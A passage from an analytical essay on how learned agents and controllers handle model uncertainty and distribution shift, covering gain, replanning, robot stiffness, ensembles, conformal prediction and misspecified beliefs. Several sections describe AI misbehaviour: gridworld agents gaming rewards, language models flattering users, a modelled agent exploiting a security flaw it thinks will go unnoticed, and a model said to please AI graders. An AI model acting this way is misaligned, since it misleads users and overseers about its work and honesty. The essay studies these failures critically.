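Real systems are rarely linear, and a linear model describes them well only near the states and actions that produced its data. Changing the gain changes which states the system reaches. Anderson lists this problem among the failures of adaptive control, noting that a model fitted to data may be valid only for a limited range of controllers, so a change based on the model can cause instability.

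Late measurements in the running example have the same effect. With a gain of 0.2, the errors went 10, 8, 6, 4.4, 3.2. A controller whose model omits the delay can fit these numbers fairly well with b = 1.24, and would therefore calculate that any gain below 1.6 is safe, when the true limit is 1. More data at a gain of 0.2 would make the controller more confident in its estimate of b but wouldn't help it find the delay.

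*Dampening parameter distributional shifts under robust control and gain scheduling* (Ramadan and Anitescu, 2024) tests this on a simulated system with two variables, x₁ and x₂. At each step, x₂ adds 0.1x₂ + 0.25x₂² to x₁. The squared term is a quarter the size of the linear term when x₂ is 0.1 and five times its size when x₂ is 2. How an action affects x₂ depends on x₁, and the effect changes sign when x₁ falls below about -0.42.

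They drew 500 operating points at random and computed a local linear model at each, as a designer of a gain schedule might. From these models they derived a robust controller with a single gain matrix that stabilises every model in the range. They also designed an ordinary optimal controller for the model at the origin. A third controller was robust in the same way as the first, but its design added a penalty for how much the joint distribution of states and actions under the new controller would differ from the one at the 500 points.

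The whole procedure was repeated 1,000 times, and a run counted as stable if neither variable reached 100 in size within 500 steps. The ordinary controller was never stable, the robust one was stable in 64.9 percent of runs, and the one with the penalty was stable in 94.8 percent. The robust design had guaranteed stability for every model in its range, but it drove the system into states where none of those models applied.

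The results come from one small system and one setting of the penalty, and about one run in twenty still failed. Ramadan and Anitescu compare their method to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and must avoid actions the records don't cover. Such a penalty limits harm from changes the controller itself would cause. It offers less protection against a change from outside, such as the robot arm's new gripper, which alters the effect of every action even in familiar positions. A controller that stays close to its old data will also take longer to discover such a change.

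## What would correspond to gain in a learned agent?

In the running example, a single number K sets how strongly the controller responds to an error. A learned agent is usually a neural network that turns camera images, joint angles or text into actions, and its response to an error depends on millions of learned weights instead of one number. Several quantities in such an agent have some of the same effect as K, but raising them doesn't always make the agent more conservative.

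### How sharply actions change with observations

The closest mathematical equivalent of K is the policy's Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of each action with respect to each observation. A small change Δx in the observation changes the action by about J·Δx. For the policy u = -Kx, J equals -K everywhere. In a neural network, J varies with the situation, and it has an entry for every pair of input and action, even when the input is a pixel irrelevant to the task.

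A larger Jacobian makes the agent more conservative only if the extra response opposes the error. An engineer who writes u = -Kx ensures this with the minus sign. An agent that learns by imitating an expert's demonstrations has no such safeguard, because the expert rarely makes large errors. Suppose an error halves at every step without control, so x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), and the expert always starts on target, so every recorded action is zero. A network that has learned u = 0.7x reproduces those records perfectly, but once something pushes it off target, the error grows by 20 percent per step.

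Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, build on an earlier proof that, in some cases, any smooth learned policy that reacts only to the current state builds up errors exponentially over time, even if the system is stable by itself and the expert controls it well. They prove that the agent can avoid this by predicting a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carrying out enough of them before it observes again. In the example, if the network responds to its observation on the first step and plans zeros for the next two, an error of 1 becomes 1.2, then 0.6, then 0.3.

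This only works if errors shrink between the policy's observations. In the system that doubles its error at each step, five steps without an observation multiply any error by 32. Zhang and colleagues point out that many robots meet the condition because a fast, simple controller underneath the learned policy keeps the arm at the commanded position. That controller is an ordinary feedback loop that runs continuously, so the learned policy can respond rarely.

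### How often the agent observes and replans

*Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) defines the execution horizon as the number of actions from a chunk that the robot executes before replanning. A shorter horizon means more frequent feedback. In the running example, suppose the controller plans with K = 0.618 and assumes b = 1.

| Steps between observations | Largest error under a steady push of 1 | Largest true b before errors grow |
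|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 5 | 5.04 | 2.02 |

Observing more often reduces the error from the push, as raising K does, but it also increases the largest tolerable b, which raising K would lower. So in this example, more frequent replanning makes the agent more conservative without the usual drawback of a high gain.

Frequent replanning can cause other problems on real robots. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied π0.5, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In one task, the robot had to pick a red cube off a conveyor belt. One saved version of the network did best when it replanned after 5 actions, succeeding in 71 percent of trials. A later version did best with 15 actions, at 67 percent. It barely moved at the start of each planned sequence, so when it replanned early it saw almost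 the same scene, planned the same slow start and never got past it.

Success also depends on whether the policy keeps moving while the network computes the next chunk of actions. With a horizon of 10 actions, policies that kept moving succeeded in 60 to 75 percent of trials, while those that stood still succeeded in only 20 percent.

Li and colleagues also tested a rule that resembles raising the gain under uncertainty. The policy sampled several chunks and replanned sooner when the predicted actions were widely spread (high entropy). This rule never beat the best fixed horizon. Li and colleagues explain that entropy is high when the scene is unfamiliar or when several actions are equally good, and a new image doesn't help with either. Entropy can also be low when the cube is about to move away. The extra sampling delayed each chunk, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy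 rule. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) reports a similar result for a rule that cut a chunk short where four samples disagreed. That rule did worse than the paper's own method and was very sensitive to the threshold.

Replanning can protect an agent only if its new plans correct errors. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested this on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. He altered one action by roughly the size of the policy's usual mistakes, then compared what happened when the robot executed its remaining actions blindly and when it replanned at every step. Most measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, errors under blind execution grew more often than they shrank. In three tasks, the median rates imply growth of 24 to 50 percent over 24 steps. Replanning rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. Goyal suggests explicitly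 training policies to recover from deviations, because ordinary imitation doesn't reliably teach recovery.

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and computer-using agents, argues that the horizon should vary with the situation. A robot moving through empty space can commit to a long plan, but touching an object or taking an action it can't undo may justify looking again much sooner.

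### How often a software agent checks its results

A software agent works in a loop. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a language model proposes an action and a separate program, the runtime, executes it and returns the result. The runtime typically also contains the rules for retrying, verifying and stopping, so a developer can change how often the agent checks its work without retraining the model.

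The number of steps between checks plays the same role as a robot's execution horizon. Suppose each edit to a program has a 5 percent chance of introducing a fault, and later edits build on earlier ones. A block of 20 edits without a test has only a 36 percent chance of being free of faults, compared with 90 percent for a block of two. More frequent checks make the agent more conservative because less work is built on an undetected mistake. They take time, and they help only if the test can reveal the fault and the agent then fixes it. Some mistakes can't be fixed after a check finds them, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

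Checking more often can also make the system less stable if results take time to appear. Suppose a new server needs one minute to start and the agent responds to the queue length at every check. Checking twice a minute instead of once increases the delay from one step to two, which lowers the highest stable gain in the running example from 1 to 0.618. An agent that ignores servers still starting up will keep ordering more for a backlog it has already dealt with.

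### Two robots with opposite rules

Stiffness is the most literal form of gain in a robot that learns. When a learned model is uncertain, one design from the late 2010s raises stiffness and another lowers it.

Beckers, Kulić and Hirche (2018), in *Stable Gaussian Process based Tracking Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems*, wanted a robot arm to follow a given path although some of the forces on it were unknown. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches a variance to each prediction, which is small near the training data and grows away from them. The motor command is

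torque = rough physical model + learned correction - K_p·(position error) - K_d·(velocity error).

Both gains rise with the variance. In a simulated arm with two links, K_p was 7 plus 400 times the variance.

| Controller | Size of position gain | Largest position error (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| Rough model only | 10 | 0.242 |
| With learned correction, fixed gain | 7.01 | 0.107 |
| With learned correction, gain rising with variance | 7.01 to 9.38 | 0.082 |

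Most of the improvement came from the learned correction. Raising the gain where the model was uncertain reduced the largest error by a further 23 percent, and the gain still stayed below the value of 10 used by the controller with no learned model. Beckers and colleagues prefer low gains where the model is good because high gains amplify noise, can push motors to their limits and are less safe around people. Their comparison doesn't include a fixed gain of 9.38 with the learned correction, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the variable gain loses in exchange for those benefits. They also prove that the error eventually stays below a fixed bound with a chosen probability, and that this bound shrinks as the model improves.

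Silvério, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Imitation Learning using Kernelized Movement Primitives*, made a robot more compliant where its model's predictions were uncertain. A person guided a KUKA arm through seven demonstrations of taking a paint roller and five of painting a board. From these, the model predicted where the robot's hand should be for each position of the person's hand, and gave a variance for each prediction. The variance was large where the demonstrations differed or where there were none.

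The controller then minimised an objective like the one in the running example, but divided the penalty on position errors by the variance. With a penalty of x²/v instead of x² in that example, the best gain falls from 0.618 at v = 1 to 0.390 at v = 4 and 0.095 at v = 100. The robot's variance levelled off at about 500 far from the demonstrations, which, with its other settings, implies a stiffness of about 0.45 newtons per metre. Someone who moved the hand 10 cm would feel a restoring force of less than 0.05 newtons. Between the two tasks the robot went almost limp, and the person could move it freely. Silvério and colleagues demonstrated this behaviour but did not compare contact forces or injuries with those of a stiffer robot.

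The directions differ because the uncertainty in the two models concerns different things. In Beckers and colleagues' model, the path is given, but the forces that will push the arm off it are uncertain. A higher gain helps against these unknown disturbances, much as people respond more strongly in an unfamiliar force field. In Silvério and colleagues' model, the path itself is uncertain, so a stiff arm might push hard toward the wrong place.

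Uncertainty about the target doesn't automatically call for a lower gain. In the running example, if the target is random with mean zero and variance s², the average penalty is x² + s². As with known noise, the extra term leaves the best gain at 0.618, with the controller aiming at the average target. The gain falls in Silvério's design because the design uses a penalty that weakens as the variance grows. That choice makes sense when a person may be standing in the robot's way, or may know better than the robot where its hand should go.

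### Recent robots that adjust their stiffness

*Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (Cufino, Mariniello and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot in which a failed prediction directly raises the gain. The robot unscrews bottle caps and pushes a metal part along a groove without knowing how much resistance it will meet. If the hand moves at less than a quarter of the commanded speed for 0.4 seconds, a layer underneath the learned policy gradually stiffens the arm, but only in the direction of the commanded motion.

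This raised the success rate from 31 of 60 trials to 54 of 60. At the two highest resistance levels, which the training demonstrations did not include, successes rose from 0 to 16 of 20. In the pushing task at the highest resistance, a controller that was stiff in every direction produced a median sideways force of 47.5 newtons, compared with 18.3 for the new layer. Cufino and colleagues say their method doesn't suit tasks that call for yielding, or situations where the robot might hit an obstacle missing from its model.

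Otake, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) used the opposite rule in *Generative Action-Chunk Sampling for Adaptive Stiffness Control in Physical Human–Robot Collaboration*. Their policy sampled ten possible action chunks, and the robot became more compliant when the chunks differed. In each trial, a person and the robot lifted a box together, and the person then pushed it in one of four directions. The adaptive robot succeeded in 57 of 60 trials, compared with 50 of 60 with a fixed medium stiffness. The first author was the only human partner. The adaptive robot could also use stiffness settings above and below the fixed one, which may explain part of the difference.

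Otake and colleagues caution that disagreement between samples doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. A policy can produce ten nearly identical chunks in a situation it has never seen, and this robot would then become stiffer. Variation between demonstrations can also mislead a controller. Khalil, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) note in *VIDP* that demonstrators may have moved differently because the objects were in different places. A controller that loosens in response to this variation could lose precision where the task requires it.

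### Caution that isn't gain

A cap on the size of actions doesn't change how the agent responds to small errors. With a cap of 1 in the running example, the controller takes longer to correct an error of 10 but responds to any error below 1.62 as before.

An agent can also be cautious in its choice of target. In *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019) prove a bound on how far a robot can stray from its planned path. Doubling all the robot's gains would halve that bound, but they keep the gains fixed and limit which landings their simulated drone attempts. It starts with slow landings and tries faster ones only when even the worst case under its current model avoids a crash.

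Preferring reversible actions is another choice about what to do. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments by Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), includes a room where an agent taking the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner and can't retrieve it. If the agent takes a longer route, it can still push the box back. The agent could follow either route with a high gain or a low one.

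Some methods instead keep an agent close to a reference policy, such as the behaviour of a human expert. This pulls the agent's gain towards that of the reference, which may be higher or lower. If the reference has a gain of 1.5 and the agent's own gain is lower, staying close to the reference makes the agent's corrections larger.

In the running example, stopping is the same as setting the gain to zero. But a robot that is also following a precomputed plan will, at zero gain, carry out the plan without responding to what it senses, so stopping it also requires cancelling the plan. Asking a person for help changes who makes the decision, but does not determine the agent's gain once it resumes.

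### A shifted bridge over lava

Another gridworld distinguishes closer use of feedback from a safer plan. The agent has to cross a bridge through a lake of lava, losing one point per step and gaining 50 when it reaches the goal. After training, the bridge moves up or down by one cell. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps. In the altered world, their average scores were -72.5 and -78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, while others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

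Leike and colleagues suggest two remedies. The agent could use feedback to sense the lava and steer around it, or it could plan a path that stays as far as possible from where the lava was in training.

The first remedy resembles a higher gain, but observing more often wouldn't have helped these agents. They already received a complete map of the grid at every step, with the lava marked. They used this feedback badly because they had never learned the right response to lava in a new place. Making the existing policy more sensitive to the map could just as easily have made its behaviour more erratic.

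The wider path doesn't require the agent to notice the change. If the map has room for a path with one clear cell between it and the lava, that path stays safe when the lava shifts by one cell. A four-step detour loses the agent four points, which is small compared with the 50 for reaching the goal. But a shift of two cells could put lava on the path, and an agent that follows its plan without checking for lava would walk into it. An agent that senses lava correctly could handle the larger shift if it observes often enough. Leike and colleagues consider both remedies important, since a wide path also protects the agent between observations.

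### When the target or the sensor is wrong

In every case where a higher gain helped, the controller had the right target and a reliable measurement of the error. A thermostat's owner sets the temperature, and the thermometer is usually about right. An AI agent may have learned its goal from imperfect examples or rewards, and it may misread what it observes.

Suppose the sensor in the running example reads 5 too high, so that a system on target appears to have an error of 5. Every stabilising gain eventually drives the system to -5. Starting on target, a gain of 0.2 takes it to -2.44 after three steps, while 0.823, the gain raised to guard against disturbances at γ² = 3, takes it to -4.97. If a person notices and pushes back with a steady force of 1, the system returns to the true target with a gain of 0.2 but settles at about -3.8 with 0.823. The higher gain therefore moves the system to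 the wrong place sooner and reduces the effect of the person's correction. The same calculation applies if the sensor is right but the target is 5 too low.

Two more gridworlds contain errors of this kind. In one, a boat is meant to sail around a track and earns points for crossing certain tiles in the right direction. Both algorithms learned to move back and forth over a tile instead of completing the course. In the other, the agent earns points for every tomato plant that looks watered, and stepping into a bucket makes all the plants look watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket. Checking more often wouldn't help, because every check from inside the bucket shows watered plants. Responding more strongly to dry plants would only send the agent to the bucket sooner.

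Leike and colleagues distinguish these failures from the lava task, where an agent that falls into lava loses reward and so has an incentive to become more robust. A faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct the fault. They describe one approach in which the agent treats its stated reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and avoids risks or asks a person when that evidence is unclear.

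Cufino's stiffening robot has no such uncertainty about its goal. The added layer takes its direction from the policy, so if the policy chooses the wrong object to push, the layer adds the force needed to move it.

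## Can an agent tell that its world model fits badly?

Cufino's robot stiffens its arm when the hand moves at less than a quarter of the commanded speed. This is a crude check on a prediction, and it works only after the hand has met resistance. An agent can compute other warning signals before it acts, but each relies on assumptions that may fail when the world changes.

How well a signal detects poor model fit depends on the kind of distribution shift. A robot arm may reach into a corner where it never practised, though the physics there is the same. Or someone may attach a new gripper, so that the same commands have different effects even in places where the arm has practised.

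| Signal | Available before acting? | Unfamiliar situation, same physics | Familiar situation, new physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | No | Reacts if the model is wrong there | Reacts if the change stands out from the noise |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | Yes | Often reacts | Silent until the models learn from new data |
| Distance from training data | Yes | Reacts | Silent |
| Bayesian posterior | Yes | Reacts if the model's assumptions hold | Reacts only if the model allows for change |
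| Conformal prediction | Yes, as an error bound | Bound may be too narrow | Bound may be too narrow |

### Prediction error after acting

Suppose the new gripper lowers b in the running example from 1 to 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With an error of 10 and a gain of 0.618, the controller predicts that its action will leave an error of 3.82, but it then measures about 6.91. The difference of 3.09 is about three times the standard deviation of the noise, so one step gives fairly clear evidence that the model is wrong. If the error is only 1, the difference is a tenth as large, and the controller needs about 100 such steps for equally strong evidence. A controller already close to its target is therefore very slow to detect the change in b.

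The warning also doesn't identify the cause. A heavy cup that adds 3.09 to the error would produce the same miss as the weak motor. On the next step, the cup would add 3.09 again, while the weak motor would cause a miss of only 2.14 because the action is smaller. That difference is about the size of the noise, so the controller would need several more steps to tell the two apart.

Designers must also choose how large a miss should trigger the alarm. If the noise is normally distributed and the controller checks ten times a second, an alarm set at three standard deviations gives a false alarm about every 37 seconds. At five standard deviations, false alarms are two days apart, but the weak motor won't usually trigger the alarm until the error reaches about 16.

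*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues) measures surprise in learned world models. One of these, DreamerV3, compresses what it has observed into an internal state. At each step it predicts the next state, then revises the prediction using the new camera images. Surprise is the relative entropy between the revised and the original prediction. In simulated driving and robot navigation, surprise rose as the researchers added more noise to the images.

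When the agent had several sensors, it kept the combination that produced the least surprise. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator by corrupting up to five sensors with faults such as glare, blocked views and delays, always leaving at least one sensor intact. The agent identified failed sensors and kept earning high rewards as more failed.

With a single sensor, the agent rejected an image if the model's error in reconstructing it was more than five standard deviations above normal and cleaning the image didn't help. It then relied on its own predictions until it received an acceptable image. Rejecting bad frames also helped Cosmos, a model that predicts video, raising an average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810 when the researchers corrupted the input video. That score covers properties such as consistency and smoothness, so a smooth video of the wrong outcome could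 still score well.

These experiments tested broken sensors but did not test changes in the physics. When the heavy cup makes the arm sag, the camera correctly shows a sag that the model didn't predict, so an agent that keeps the least surprising sensors might ignore the camera. The single-sensor test evaluates each image without using what came before, so a clear picture of a sagging arm may not set off the alarm.

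### When every model in the ensemble is wrong

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce, so designers often use the spread of the predictions as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a command of u moves a robot's hand by u units, up to the motor's limit of 3. The training data contain only commands between 0 and 2. Four straight-line models, each fitted to a different noisy sample, have slopes of 0.97, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.03.

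| Command | Predicted movements | Spread (standard deviation) | True movement | Error of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97, 0.99, 1.01, 1.03 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.94, 1.98, 2.02, 2.06 | 0.04 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.7, 9.9, 10.1, 10.3 | 0.22 | 3 | 7 |

The spread grows outside the data, but at a command of 10 the error is more than 30 times as large as the spread. Adding a hundred more straight lines wouldn't help, since none of them can level off at 3, but adding a different kind of model might. The curve u - 0.02u² differs from the average line by only 0.08 at a command of 2 but by 2 at a command of 10, so including it would make the disagreement much easier to notice. Neural networks can fit curves, but networks with the same architecture and data can still make similar mistakes outside the data.

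The ensemble fails to detect the change to a new gripper even within the range of the training data, because all its models learned from the old gripper and still estimate that b is about 1.

### Distance from the training data

In the motor example, a command of 10 is 8 units beyond the nearest data, which is already a warning that the model may be wrong there. In 2019, Liu and colleagues used this distance to bound the model's error, in work where a simulated drone attempted faster landings only as its model improved. The error is at most a constant plus the distance times the sum of two numbers, the maximum steepness of the true function and that of the model. Both are 1 here, so the bound is 16 plus the constant, which is loose but covers the actual error of 7. To calculate the bound, the designer has to know in advance how steep the true function can be.

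They also prove a bound on the average error, which grows with the largest ratio between how often the agent will visit a state and how often that state appears in the data. If a planned landing spends 50 times as much time at some speed as the training flights did, the bound can be 50 times as large. To stay safe, the agent has to choose flights similar to its past ones.

In the experiments, Liu and colleagues replaced the proved bound with a simpler one, a multiple of their model's predicted standard deviation. They used half a standard deviation for a pendulum in wind and one for the drone. If the predicted distributions were exactly right, individual errors would exceed these limits 62 percent of the time for the pendulum and 32 percent for the drone. Both simulated systems stayed safe, but this is only weak evidence of how well the proved bound works.

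These guarantees assume that only the situations change, not the physics. Distance is also hard to define for camera images, because a change in lighting that may not matter alters nearly every pixel, while a traffic light turning red alters very few.

### What a posterior can miss

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each candidate model, then raises the probabilities of those that predict the data well. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. If the true model is among the candidates and stays the same, a wide posterior is a reasonable sign that the agent needs more data.

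Suppose the learner assumes that b never changes. From 1,000 records with the old gripper, each with an action of size 1, it estimates b as 1 with a standard deviation of 0.032. After 100 records with the new gripper, its estimate is 0.955 and the standard deviation has fallen slightly, to 0.030. The true value is now 0.5, about 15 standard deviations away. The standard deviation still fell because, in this type of model, it depends on the number and size of the actions, not on how badly the predictions missed.

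A learner that allows b to drift would adapt faster, but it could then suffer from turn-off. Gaussian processes also depend on a prior assumption about how smoothly the unknown function varies. Liu and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with their own method and found this assumption hard to tune, especially when the model had to predict several quantities at once.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts an error bound around the output of any model, without assuming that the model is right. The designer tests the model on cases it didn't train on and sorts the errors by size. With 99 of these calibration cases, the error on a new case has at least a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. The proof assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that all orderings of the 100 cases are equally likely.

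In the running example with the old gripper, this gives a bound of about 1.64. With the new gripper, the true result falls within the bound 86 percent of the time after an action of 1, but only 7 percent of the time after an action of 6.18. The bound is least reliable when the controller makes a large correction. An agent can also break the guarantee by changing its policy, because the new policy takes it to different states from those in the calibration set.

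Even without a shift, the 90 percent coverage is an average over all cases. If one case in ten is rare, a bound that covers 95 percent of common cases and 45 percent of rare ones meets the target.

Counting misses can reveal a shift. If misses are independent and happen 10 percent of the time, five or more should occur in about one of every 600 ten-step runs. But as with any other check on prediction error, the agent can count misses only after it has acted.

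### Planners look for mistakes

A model can be accurate on average and still mislead an agent that uses it to choose between plans. Suppose 100 plans are all worth zero, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 plans, it will be about 3.85, even though the model is just as accurate, because the planner has more errors to choose from and picks the most favourable one.

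Subtracting a penalty for disagreement between models helps only if the models disagree where their predictions are wrong. Suppose a planner wants to move the hand as far as possible with the motor described above. It will choose the command of 10, which actually moves the hand 3. All four models predict a movement of about 10, and even a penalty of five times the spread would reduce the apparent value only to about 8.9.

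### Policies that make no predictions

A model-free policy chooses actions without predicting their effects, so it may have no predictions to compare with what happens. Some model-free agents estimate their future reward, and rewards that suddenly fall short of the estimate could serve as a warning. A designer can also train a separate world model just to monitor the policy.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that a capable agent must have predictive knowledge even if nobody built a world model into it. In the proof, the agent has to bet, before trying an action n times, on whether it will succeed at most k times or more than k times. The values of k at which it changes its answer show how likely it thinks success is.

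Suppose an action succeeds 70 percent of the time and the agent will try it ten times. A perfect bettor on the number of successes chooses "more than k" for every k from 0 to 6 and "at most k" from 7 upwards. Nayebi's formula subtracts a half from the number of "more" bets, which is seven, and divides by ten to estimate the success rate at 0.65. If the agent does well on average across such bets for every state and action, an observer can use them to reconstruct an approximate model of its world.

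The guarantee is weak for realistic numbers. With 100 attempts per bet and an average shortfall of 5 percent from perfect betting, the theorem allows an average error of about 0.25 in the estimated probabilities. An observer would also have to pose about 40,000 bets to cover a world with ten states and four actions. The proof for fully observed worlds assumes that the world's dynamics don't change, and Nayebi notes that the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its tasks never test. So a policy may contain a good model of its training world and still lack any signal that the model fits a new world badly.

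### Growing confident in a wrong model

A model is misspecified when none of the candidates the learner considers is right. With more data, a Bayesian learner then moves towards the candidate with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, averaged over the actions the learner has taken. The learner can become very sure of that candidate even though it is wrong. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use a theory from economics to argue that such learning explains why language models flatter users, invent facts and deceive.

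In their model of flattery, an assistant either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects them, and the user then approves or doesn't. The assistant assumes that the two approval rates always add up to 1. If agreement wins approval with probability θ, it assumes that correction does so with probability 1 - θ. In reality the rates are p_S for agreement and p_H for correction. An assistant that agrees a fraction π of the time ends up with

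θ = π·p_S + (1 - π)·(1 - p_H).

The assistant prefers to agree if θ is above 0.5. Suppose users approve of 60 percent of agreements and 80 percent of corrections. An assistant that always agrees settles on θ = 0.6 and concludes that users would approve of only 40 percent of corrections. After 1,000 agreements, it is 95 percent sure that this figure lies between 37 and 43 percent. It would have to correct users at least 334 times against its own judgement before the evidence changed its preference.

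The assistant can't detect its mistake from prediction errors, because it expects approval 60 percent of the time when it agrees and gets it that often. The mistake is about corrections, which it never makes. If it made ten corrections as an experiment, the results would probably raise suspicion, because eight or more approvals would have a probability of only about 1 percent if its belief were true. But somebody has to run that test and be willing to question the assumption that the approval rates for agreeing and correcting add up to 1.

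Different approval rates lead to different behaviour:

| Approval of agreement | Approval of correction | Long-run behaviour in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Corrects the user |
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Agrees |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Can get stuck on either |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Keeps switching |

So rewarding honesty more than flattery isn't always enough. Xu and colleagues compare their assistant with one that already knows both approval rates, but a fair comparison should use an assistant that has the right model and still has to learn the rates. An assistant that estimates the two rates separately fits that description, and it also gets stuck if it starts with a low estimate for corrections and never tries one. Part of the trap therefore comes from a lack of exploration.

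Their model of deception supports this reading. An agent can report a security flaw for 10 points or exploit it, which earns 100 points if nobody notices and loses 100 if somebody does. Exploiting has the higher expected score only if the risk of being caught is below 45 percent. An agent that considers only risks of 10 percent or less will always exploit the flaw, even if it gets caught every time. Its choice depends on where its range of beliefs about the risk lies relative to 45 percent. Xu and colleagues state that, as long as the true risk exceeds 45 percent, it makes no difference whether that range includes the true value.

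This second trap is also much easier to detect. An agent that expects a risk of at most 10 percent and gets caught ten times in a row has seen something with a probability of at most one in ten billion under its own model. A separate monitor could raise an alarm at once. The agent can't respond because it has no better belief to switch to.

Xu and colleagues tested both models on six language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano. In the flattery experiment, each run lasted 50 steps, and the language model received its last ten choices and their scores. All six rarely agreed with mistaken users when approval was low for agreement and high for correction. They switched most often when both approval rates were low, as the theory predicts.

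A much simpler rule also predicts this switching: repeat the last choice if the user approved, and change it otherwise. An agent following this rule switches on about 65 percent of steps when its two choices have approval rates of 30 and 40 percent, compared with 27 percent when the rates are 60 and 80 percent. The switching is therefore not good evidence that the language models had misspecified beliefs.

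In the deception experiment, "overconfident" models exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when they were certain to be caught. But their instructions were to estimate the risk at under 10 percent and rarely change this estimate, "even after failures". The "pessimistic" models almost never exploited the flaw, but their instructions also made safety their highest priority, which changes the goal as well as the belief. These results may show only that the models followed instructions. The mathematics is sound for learners that fit its assumptions, but the experiments don't establish that language models do.

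### How often language models guess

A language-model agent can also state how confident it is. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argued that common benchmarks discourage caution because they reward right answers without penalising wrong ones. Under such scoring, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. On the firm's test of difficult factual questions, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

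That test, AA-Omniscience, subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50 percent sure. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. The rest are partial answers and questions it declined. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate was 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

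Artificial Analysis removed some easy questions in October. The new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists hallucination rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, with a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly, implying a hallucination rate of roughly 70 percent. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. It answered fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but was much better at declining those it would have gotten wrong.

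A model can have a low rate without good judgement. One that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and on an earlier list from Artificial Analysis, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 percent. A high rate also doesn't prove that a model can't judge its own knowledge. If it is 60 percent sure of an answer, guessing raises its expected score, and 40 percent of such guesses will be wrong even if it is perfectly calibrated.

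These tests cover facts, but an agent also needs to know whether its next action will work. Over a long task, slight overconfidence about each step adds up. If an agent is 95 percent sure of each of 20 independent steps, it should expect a 36 percent chance of making no mistake, as with the 20 untested edits. If it is right only 90 percent of the time, the chance is 12 percent. Somebody would need to grade about 150 steps to tell 95 percent from 90 percent with reasonable confidence. Multiplying the figures is misleading if the steps all depend on one assumption, such as which version of a program is running, because they may then all succeed or fail together.

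### Good predictions and the wrong goal

An agent can also predict the world correctly but pursue the wrong aim. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent receives correct rewards in training but learns a goal that matches the intended one only in the training situations. For example, a robot might be trained to put cups on a shelf in rooms where the shelf is always under a window. It may learn to take cups to the window instead. In a room with the shelf on the opposite wall, it would then carry the cup to the window and release it there.

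The robot's world model may have predicted the fall perfectly. In that case there is no prediction error, an ensemble of world models agrees, and the conformal bounds hold. A measure of distance from the training data might rise in the unfamiliar room, but it might rise just as much with new wallpaper. There is also no warning for the earlier controller whose target was 5 too low. Starting from the true target, it correctly predicts that its measured error will fall from 5 to 1.91.

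Greater knowledge doesn't necessarily fix this. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy. Yet in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is a commentator's judgement, not a measurement of goal misgeneralisation. Mowshowitz also describes the model as very good at pleasing AI graders, which would point to a fault in the rewards rather than to goal misgeneralisation.

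To detect a wrong goal, an agent needs predictions about what people want. It could learn several possible goals that fit its training equally well and ask for help when they would lead to different actions. This has the same weakness as the ensemble of straight lines, because all the learned goals may involve looking for the window. The agent could also predict how people will react to its actions. If somebody then picked the cup up off the floor and put it on the shelf, there would be a prediction error, but only after the cup had fallen.

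## Does caution triggered by uncertainty help learned agents after a shift?

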